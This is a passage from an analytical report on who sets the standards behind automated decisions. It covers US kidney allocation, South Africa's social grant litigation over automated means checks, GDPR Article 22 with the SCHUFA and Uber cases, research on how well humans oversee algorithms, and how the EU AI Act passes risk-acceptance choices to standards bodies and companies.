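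Patients have also sued UNOS in a proposed class action, claiming that it lengthened Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has asked to leave the case, saying its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. Whether that silence makes UNOS liable is for the court to decide, but the defence is less convincing as an account of who made the value choice. The network set the cut-off of 20 and left hospitals to decide how to measure against it, so the choice of equation affected people's place in a national queue. The 2022 ban shows that the network could set a rule for this.

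### Kidneys and control of the network in late 2026

The kidney score is on hold, so the answers that 431 people gave in 2022 have not yet affected who gets a kidney. HRSA ordered a pause on new continuous distribution work from July 2025, until the network had dealt with list-skipping. At that month's Kidney Committee meeting, one member objected that the two projects could go ahead together and that the new score would ease many of the same problems (OPTN, 2025). The new policies that the Board approved on 6 November 2026 concerned patient safety and donor families (HRSA, 2026).

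Control of the network is also changing. A 2023 law allowed the government to break up the single contract that UNOS had always held. In January 2026, the economist Alvin Roth's blog post *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* noted that UNOS would keep running allocation for the time being. The OPTN (2026) summary of a February meeting describes a move to a system that the government owns and contractors operate, with the existing contractor still supporting the matching software. By June, HRSA had chosen the technology company GDIT to take over work on patient safety and compliance (OPTN, 2026, summary of the June Board meeting).

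The current Board took office only in July 2025, after a special election. Federal law guarantees patients and donors a share of the seats, and in March 2026 the Board fell short of that share. According to the OPTN (2026) summary of the March meeting, the Board could not hold formal votes until it had filled the gap.

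## South Africa's social grant: a court reviews how need is measured

The US transplant network asked patients what its formula should value. In South Africa, campaigners spent about two years asking the government to change how it decides who is poor enough for a welfare grant, and then sued. In January 2025 a High Court judge struck down most of the rules they had challenged, including the automated checks at the centre of the system. The government appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in late November 2026.

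The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as an emergency payment of 350 rand a month to unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand, about 23 US dollars, to people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people receive it and that the government has extended it to March 2028.

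### How the vetting works

Judge Leonard Twala's ruling in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes the procedure, which the South African Social Security Agency runs.

1. The applicant fills in an online form, the only way to apply since April 2022. It asks how the applicant usually gets basic necessities and how much money came in last month, including gifts.
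2. The agency looks for signs of other income in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. It checks with banks how much money the applicant received that month. If the total is above 624 rand, it refuses the grant. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank's answer prevails.
4. Someone who disagrees with a refusal has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, but can't submit any evidence that the agency didn't have when it decided.

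The agency repeats the bank and database checks every month. The regulations describe fixed rules rather than a trained model, but small changes to those rules affect millions of people. In April 2022 the government made applications online-only, made the bank check decisive, and set the income limit at 350 rand. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Because the rules changed together, we can't tell from these totals how much each change contributed to the drop.

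The charity Black Sash sued that June. The government settled and raised the limit to 624 rand, which matched the food poverty line at the time, an official estimate of the cost of enough food to live on. By March 2023, about 14 million people were applying and 8.3 million were being approved. The limit is still 624 rand, although the food poverty line had reached 855 rand by June 2026, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026).

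### What counts as having money

People qualify under the regulations if they don't receive "income or financial support" above the limit, but the regulations didn't define either term. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the National Treasury said in its appeal papers that the terms cover "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive". The High Court adopted narrower definitions, under which income means regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support means regular money that benefits the applicant and that the applicant has a legal right to receive.

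Suppose a woman earns 300 rand from regular cleaning work, receives a one-off gift of 250 rand from her brother, and lets a neighbour use her account to receive 200 rand.

| Deposit | Bank check | Treasury's definition | High Court's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning work | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Brother's gift | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Neighbour's money | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total in rand | 750 | 550 | 300 |
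| Result | Refused | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The bank check gives the wrong answer even by the Treasury's definition, because it records the size of a deposit but not its purpose. Like the hospital software that used cost as a measure of illness, it relies on a number that is easy to collect.

Whether the brother's gift should count is a value choice that a better check would not settle. The Treasury argued that someone who receives a gift of 1,000 rand doesn't need emergency help that month and can qualify again the next. That is a reasonable view of a grant meant for immediate need. Twala answered that the Constitution puts the duty to help on the state, and a relative's gift doesn't release the state from it. The Treasury's rule also cancels much of the gift's benefit, since someone given 650 rand loses the 370 rand grant and ends up only 280 rand better off.

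But the court's definition is awkward too, because someone who received several thousand rand in irregular gifts would still qualify. The Treasury said that not counting loans and large gifts would be very expensive and gave a figure of 60 billion rand a year. The judgment reports this figure in some places as the increase and in others as the new total.

### Which mistakes to accept

The Treasury told the High Court that the bank check ensures the grant goes to the clearly neediest people, and that appeals can correct wrongful refusals. This puts more weight on preventing wrongful payments than wrongful refusals. Under the threshold rule, an agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment should refuse someone only when it is at least two-thirds sure that they have too much money to qualify. An old entry in an unemployment database can't justify that much confidence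 when people move in and out of work quickly.

The campaigners cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU and a National Treasury team, which found that the agency's unemployment data were one to two years out of date. The report estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, who might make up almost everyone rejected. If so, the checks were stopping very few ineligible people. The estimate predates the current income limit, so it is only a rough guide to the system today.

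At the 2026 appeal hearing, the campaigners said that database errors wrongly excluded 33 per cent of people and that 99 per cent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That failure rate doesn't show whether the refusals were correct. When applicants can't submit new evidence, they can't prove that a deposit was a loan or that a database is out of date, so most appeals would fail even if many refusals were wrong.

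### The case in the High Court

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, filed their case in July 2023. The institute says 79 grant applicants supported it with sworn statements. The two groups relied mainly on section 27 of the Constitution, which gives people who can't support themselves a right to "appropriate social assistance". The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve this right over time. The groups argued that the application process, the automated checks and the low payments unlawfully shut out millions of people the grant was meant to help.

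The government replied that the grant was temporary and that any system handing out public money needs safeguards. It defended the online form as quick and simple, and said that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or, in rural areas, their chief. The Treasury mainly argued that any extra spending on this grant would have to come from something else, because social grants already cost 250 billion rand a year and the state expected to spend 321.6 billion rand more than it raised in 2024/25.

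Twala ruled for the campaigners on nearly every point.

| Rule or practice | Order |
|---|---|
| Online applications only | Invalid; people may also apply at the agency's offices |
| Counting every deposit as means | Replaced by the court's definitions |
| Database checks and bank checks | Invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | Invalid; applicants may submit it |
| No payments once the year's budget runs out | Invalid |
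| Failure to pay approved applicants, 10 to 15 per cent of them each month | Unlawful; the agency must produce a plan within four months |
| 624 rand limit and 370 rand grant | Invalid; the minister must produce a plan within four months to raise both over time |

The campaigners lost one substantive claim. Twala allowed the form's questions about gifts and basic necessities, because the agency can ask about money without counting all of it as income. He also did not set a new amount for the grant, although Daily Maverick (2026) reported that he had raised it to 624 rand. He said courts are not experts in budgeting and left the amount to the government.

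Twala agreed that the grant needed safeguards, but only to keep out people who weren't entitled to it. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the agency's own reports called the bank check a "blunt instrument". The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on but budgeted for 10.5 million, and Twala concluded from this that it kept the checks to pay fewer people. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence of harm. The Treasury said it based the budget partly on the previous year's spending, which would produce the same gap if officials had trusted a bad check. But whatever the motive, it is hard to call a check reasonable when everyone involved knows it is inaccurate.

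The ruling also dealt with who may set the standard. By law, the social development minister needs the finance minister's agreement to provide the grant. The campaigners said the Treasury had used its control of the money to press for barriers to the grant, and the Treasury said the law gave it a veto over the regulations. Twala held that the agreement requirement covers money and doesn't let the finance minister dictate rules that keep applicants out.

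The order on the bank check may go too far. The campaigners had offered a narrower alternative that would have made the agency ignore the check's results until it satisfied the court that it had fixed specific faults, such as counting money twice when it moves between members of a household. Twala instead struck down the rule itself, which left the agency with the applicant's own declaration and answers. The minister could write a rule for a better check, but the order allowed no time for this before the old rule lapsed. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as a call for close monitoring of automated decisions, which he says are not inherently unlawful.

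### The appeal

In March 2025 Twala let the government appeal the whole ruling because the case was complex and important to the public. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Three months later it had not ruled, so the agency was still using the bank check and the 624-rand limit.

In GroundUp's report on the hearing, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury said that what the campaigners wanted could cost between 93 billion and 139 billion rand a year. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, answered that they wanted increases closer to inflation, and that the last increase, of 20 rand a month, had cost about 2 billion. The court's order doesn't set an amount, so it doesn't require the larger sum. But the Treasury also estimated in its papers that paying the grant at its present value to 16.8 million people would cost 70.6 billion rand,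 about double what it cost in early 2025. Reaching everyone who is eligible would be expensive even without an increase.

The judges asked why people who can't afford a phone couldn't get help at an office. The department's lawyer said that replacing the automated process with a staffed one would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. Brickhill replied that office applications would be an extra option for the minority of new applicants who couldn't apply online. The department had also argued in its papers that complaints on Twitter proved that applicants could get online, but people without internet access couldn't have posted those complaints.

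According to GroundUp's *SASSA expects to save R341-million by tightening screenings*, two students at Stellenbosch University found that criminals had filed large numbers of applications using the identity numbers of people who had just turned 18. This is a reason to secure the website, and perhaps to keep some checks, but it weakens the government's claim that online applications prevent fraud, and with it the case for refusing to meet applicants in person.

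### Courts as a place to revise standards

Courts can make a government justify its rules. For two years, the departments listened to campaigners' objections but didn't remove the barriers. In court, they had to defend each rule with evidence, and they conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. A judge can see that the reasons for the existing check are poor without knowing how to design a better one.

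Lawsuits can take a long time. More than three years after the campaigners filed their case, the people they sued on behalf of had received nothing from it. The case has also delayed other reform. Damons reports that the department has drafted a permanent basic income policy, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the appeal ruling. The Treasury also doubts that the policy is affordable. But lawsuits can also work faster. Black Sash sued in June 2022, and the higher income limit was in place by August.

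Courts also depend on someone suing, and people who can't buy food can't pay lawyers. South African law lets organisations sue in the public interest, which largely solves this problem for a grant with millions of applicants and an active campaign behind it, but less so for smaller groups. A ruling on one grant also may not protect people on another. While the appeal was pending, the Treasury made the agency's funding conditional on income verification and database cross-checks across the wider grant system, according to the Parliament of South Africa. Members of parliament can challenge such measures without a lawsuit, and GroundUp's *R4.8-billion meant for social grants goes unspent* reports that some of them asked whether stricter verification had kept eligible people from getting grants. But they had questioned officials about this system for years without getting the rules changed.

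The hardest objection is that judges don't raise taxes or choose between grants and hospitals, and voters can't remove them for getting it wrong. Brickhill replied that a budget can never justify arbitrary exclusions. If the government can afford to help only 10 million people, he argued, it should tighten the eligibility criteria openly instead of relying on faulty databases to turn people away. Voters could then see the choice and judge it. But Twala also held that letting the income limit fall behind the cost of living breached section 27, so a government that openly lowered the limit to save money could soon be back in court.

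## European data protection law: when a person must take part in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's general rule on automated decisions about people. It covers banks, employers and ride-hailing apps as well as welfare offices. Organisations remain free to choose their own targets and thresholds, but Article 22 limits when a computer may apply them without a person taking part.

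### What Article 22 restricts

Under Article 22, people have a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has legal effects. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly serious effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

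The article has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards of its own. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

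A company can either involve a person before the decision is made, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or qualify for an exception and offer human intervention afterwards. The second option protects only people who know to ask. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

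The first option depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes European regulators' 2017 guidance that it must be "not a token review". In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority said that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it.

### When a score is the decision

Many organisations buy scores from another company and then make the decision themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

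SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, which it treated as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

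SCHUFA's position resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists should supply the probability and let the user decide what to do with it. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score largely determined what happened to the applicant.

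The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would know how the score worked but have no special duty to reveal it, while the bank might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations have to comply even if nobody complains.

This reasoning suits cases like OQ's, but the ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. If a bank rejected 70 per cent of low scorers and approved the rest after properly reviewing their finances, SCHUFA could plausibly argue that the bank was deciding. SCHUFA's legal duties would therefore depend on how its customer used the score, even if SCHUFA produced the same number by the same method.

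Rijo reports that a later CJEU ruling, in February 2025, requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. An organisation that thinks this would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for letting software cut drivers off from work. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

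Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, signs of fraud included taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

| Reason | Consequence | What the regulator found | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary suspension | Software decided alone | Suspensions were usually brief, and staff reviewed any permanent removal |
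| Low ratings | Temporary suspension | Software decided alone | Its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent removal | Software decided alone | It never automated permanent removals |

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the fault as a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

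The finding on fraud suspensions looks the hardest for Uber to overturn. In its published answer, Uber said these suspensions were usually brief but didn't deny that software imposed them. It would then have to argue that a short suspension isn't serious enough for Article 22 to apply, which is difficult when a suspended driver can't earn anything through the app. The two sides disagree about the facts of the permanent removals, so the result there will depend on Uber's records.

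Evidence that employees took part in a decision might not be enough to satisfy the law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for a group of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

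Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would be about 6.5 million euros per driver, but the 126 covers only one year of a four-year period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published the total number of drivers affected, so outsiders can't calculate the fine per driver more fairly. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 per cent of turnover, or 1.78 billion euros, and the fine is a little under half of that.

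The rule that Uber broke may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then decide by software alone even if a person could have made the same decision. But a later draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appears to have dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the move.

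### Looser rules in Britain, stricter ones in Canada

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Organisations there may now generally automate significant decisions without the contract, consent or specific law that EU law still requires, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. Under the new Article 22C, they must tell people about the decision and then let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

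These safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Under Article 22A, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that this leaves a gap. Suppose software recommends refusing two people a benefit. One refusal goes out automatically, and that applicant has all the rights in Article 22C. In the other case, an official spends ten minutes on the file, accepts the recommendation and signs. If those ten minutes count as meaningful involvement, the second applicant has none of those rights, even though the software may have influenced the outcome just as much. EU law has a similar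 gap, but the SCHUFA ruling narrows it by allowing the score itself to count as the decision.

Huq argues that an older rule of English public law can help. The rule, established in the *Tameside* case in the 1970s, is that officials must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision needs. In that case, an education minister ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. The minister thought the council had too little time to select grammar school pupils because teachers were refusing to help, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Huq thinks that an official who relies heavily on software should therefore also ask whether it is suitable and reliable.

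This would make officials examine the system as well as the applicant's file. But judges would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough, which is hard to prove. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested stricter review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can become more demanding as officials rely more on a system. Either way, applicants could complain about the software only if they knew it was involved.

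Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists or replaces officials. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, from I, for brief and easily reversible effects, to IV, for irreversible ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must be able to intervene during the process, and a person must make the final decision. The directive applies only to the federal government, so it does not cover Canadian banks or ride-hailing companies.

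### How well people check software

These rules make sense if the people involved notice when the software is wrong. The evidence that they do is weak.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by software in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, although the professionals' own biases still affected them.

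Training may not solve the problem. In a small trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received correct advice. The trial had no group working without advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without a chatbot.

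*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

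A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

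As in the Amsterdam example, a reviewer who cancels flags at random is visibly overriding the system, but the remaining flags are wrong just as often.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), another American study, reports results more favourable to judges. In its randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not make the decisions on cash bail more accurate, but decisions based on the score alone would have been worse. Whether a person improves on a system therefore seems to depend on the person, the system and the task, and a law that only requires a person to take part can't guarantee that any of these is suitable.

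Ben Green thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. The policies may therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. They also shift blame for errors from the agency and its supplier to that official. Green would instead require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case before the system goes into use.

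The research supports Green's demand for evidence more strongly than it supports giving up on reviewers. One in ten judges in the bail study made the system better, and an agency could look for reviewers like them. It could slip cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work and record how many they catch. Few laws require such a test, but an agency that never runs one has little basis for telling the public that its reviewers are a safeguard.

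### Individual justice

Most of these studies measure how accurate or biased decisions are across many cases. Such measures can miss a reason for human involvement that Reuben Binns gives in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He bases it on individual justice, the idea that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case rather than one that generalises from other people's.

A statistical model predicts what someone will do from what similar people did. More data narrows the comparison group, but the prediction is still based on a group. A human reviewer can notice something that nobody thought to record. In the South African example, an official who spoke to the woman could have learned that some of the money in her account belonged to a neighbour. The designers could add a rule about neighbours' money, but the next applicant may have a different problem that they didn't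 anticipate.

People also generalise, often badly. An official with discretion may believe only articulate applicants, so individual justice can conflict with treating like cases alike. Human reviewers may also ignore the individual. Australia's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reinstate a delivery rider after finding that the company's employees had focused on a customer rating below 85 per cent and not considered the rider's view. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*.

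Binns's argument therefore supports involvement in which the reviewer must hear from the person affected, consider facts that the software never had, and be free to depart from its answer. A reviewer who sees only a score and an approve button can't provide individual justice, even if the law counts this as human involvement.

### One decision or the standard behind it

Even an excellent reviewer usually applies a standard that someone else has set. Suppose a company removes 1,000 drivers a year because their average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. Careful reviewers find that 50 of them had low ratings because of a fault in the app, and reinstate them. The other 950 lose their work because the company decided that a rating below 4.6 was unacceptable. A cut-off of 4.4 might have spared most of them, but a reviewer who applied it would be disobeying company policy.

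Reviewers also see only the cases that reach them. The hospital software that predicted cost did not prompt a doctor when a very ill patient had a low score, so the doctor had no decision to correct.

Article 22 is mainly about individual decisions. The Dutch authority objected that Uber's software removed drivers before a person had looked at their cases. PPC Land notes that the GDPR doesn't prohibit scoring or removing drivers, so Uber could keep the same ratings cut-off if its employees genuinely considered each case. Moor would give up human override in some circumstances, but not human control over basic goals. An organisation can do roughly the reverse and still comply with Article 22, by letting staff override single decisions without ever debating the goal.

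A new Dutch lawsuit shows how awkward this focus on single decisions can be. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. No employee could seriously consider every fare while the passenger waited. But people could examine the pay formula, see which drivers lose by it and change it. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to redesign the process or qualify for an exception, but having a person approve fares one by one would do little for the drivers.

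Some laws deal with the standard directly. Canadian departments need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before a level IV system can operate. Seattle requires large delivery apps to set clear policies on when they remove workers and to share those policies with them. The policies must also be "reasonably related" to safe and efficient operations, according to Legal Newsline. Uber and Instacart sued to block the law, but a federal appeals court refused in March 2026 (City of Seattle, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 2026). The companies still write the policies, so workers have no vote on the cut-off, but they can read it and argue that it has little to do with safety or efficiency. A reviewer applying the cut-off to a single account has no power to decide that question.

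## The EU AI Act: how a law passes value choices to others

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, goes further than Article 22 by regulating the systems themselves, including how companies design and test them. Lawmakers settled some value choices in the text. For others, they used general terms such as "acceptable" and left companies, standards committees and regulators to decide what those terms mean.

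### Bans and the high-risk list

The European Parliament and the Council banned a few uses outright in Article 5 of the Act, including certain kinds of social scoring, manipulation and predictive policing, and some uses of facial and emotion recognition. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Somebody still has to decide how much protection is adequate, because a company that sells a general image generator breaks these bans if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

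High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. According to the National Law Review, the Act's list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most other systems carry only transparency duties, or no binding duties specific to their risks.

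The European Commission may add uses to the list or remove them, and Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. A provider whose product falls in a listed area can avoid the duties by deciding that the product poses no significant risk, but it has to record its reasons and register the product. This exemption doesn't cover products that profile people, so most software in the listed areas that scores individuals remains subject to the duties.

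### Acceptable risk, from the law to a company

Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk product. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them. The remaining risk, called residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The lawmakers did not specify who judges it or how much risk is acceptable.

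The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this test unworkable, especially if read narrowly. It preferred Parliament's amendments introducing reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, partly because they were more open about the value judgements involved. The final article still requires providers to design out risks as far as "technically feasible", but how much risk may remain depends on what counts as "acceptable".

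*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting that word using a principle from safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost far too much for the good it would do. This test is usable, but a company applying it to recruitment software would still have to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent one unfair rejection.

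The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write European standards that turn the Act's requirements into working instructions. Their draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of a harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Lawmakers left this choice to the standards organisations, which then left it to providers. The draft makes the provider's management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria. Its guidance on fundamental rights is in a non-binding five-page annex.

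Suppose two companies sell identical software that screens job applications. In tests, it wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants under 50 and 11 per cent of those over 50. If it screens 10,000 qualified people over 50 in a year, it rejects 1,100 of them, 300 more than it would at the younger group's rate. One company's managers accept a gap of up to 4 percentage points, and the other's accept a gap of up to 2. The first company can sell the product and the second has to improve it. Both might be following the standard, if each can support its limit with evidence.

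According to the German technical association VDE, the standard ranks the possible remedies, with safer design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. After applying them, the provider assesses the overall residual risk. It may sell the product only if it finds that risk acceptable, in which case it describes the risk in the instructions for use.

An employer then decides whether to buy the software with that risk. An employer who buys it without understanding the warning unknowingly exposes applicants to the risk. National market surveillance authorities can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a product, and an applicant may be able to sue the employer for age discrimination. But providers check their own compliance for most systems on the list, so an outside official may not examine the 3-point gap until employers have used the software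 for years.

### Who writes the standard

CEN and CENELEC's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of which, including Britain and Türkiye, are not in the EU. These bodies send experts to a joint committee on AI, where working groups try to reach consensus on a text. The national bodies then vote on the finished draft, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If they approve it, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

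Trade unions, consumer groups and some other organisations can join the discussions but cannot vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee sent the risk management draft to the Commission in December 2025, before any public consultation. Germany's consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by DIN, the national standards body. DIN sells the draft from 173.40 euros. The British standards body, BSI, invited people to read the draft and comment online. The document was still a draft in early December 2026.

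Taking part in the committee's work requires time and money, which a large software company can spare more easily than a charity. An older applicant whom the software rejected is unlikely to know that the committee exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has examined whether relying on standards leaves a gap in the protection of fundamental rights, and how civil society groups could fill it.

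European standards are voluntary, but following one brings a legal advantage. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and a standard that confers it is a harmonised standard. The provider can then more easily justify the CE mark. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that this mark shows that a product complies with the regulation. A company may prove compliance another way, but must then work out for itself what proof will satisfy a regulator.

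### The Karlsruhe study

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Heidelberg University trace who ends up making the Act's value choices. They call it "normative ambiguity" when people assessing a risk disagree about which values, concepts or limits should apply. They find such disagreement over human dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good.

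| Choice | Example | Who makes it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which concept of a right to use | Privacy as anonymity, or as freedom to shape one's own life | Standards bodies, or else providers and deployers |
| How to measure risks and add them up | Combining several kinds of harm in one score | Standards bodies and providers |
| How to balance conflicting values | Efficient lending against individual treatment of borrowers | Mostly providers and deployers |
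| What level of risk to accept | How many people a system may wrongly reject | The Commission, through the high-risk categories, then standards bodies, providers and deployers |

The first choice can decide whether a system is acceptable. In one of the study's examples, a Finnish tribunal ruling on automated credit decisions objected both to the use of legally protected characteristics and to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. A provider that took the second objection seriously could hardly sell a credit score, while one that understood fairness as equal error rates between groups could sell one after some adjustment. It would still have to choose among measures that can conflict, as Amsterdam did.

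Risk is also hard to measure. Limits on workplace chemicals can draw on evidence about the dose at which people fall ill, but no experiment can show how much loss of dignity is unacceptable. The draft standard nevertheless builds on methods from product safety. Orwat and colleagues warn that a number looks objective even when it contains several value judgements, and that people tend to ignore what has not been measured.

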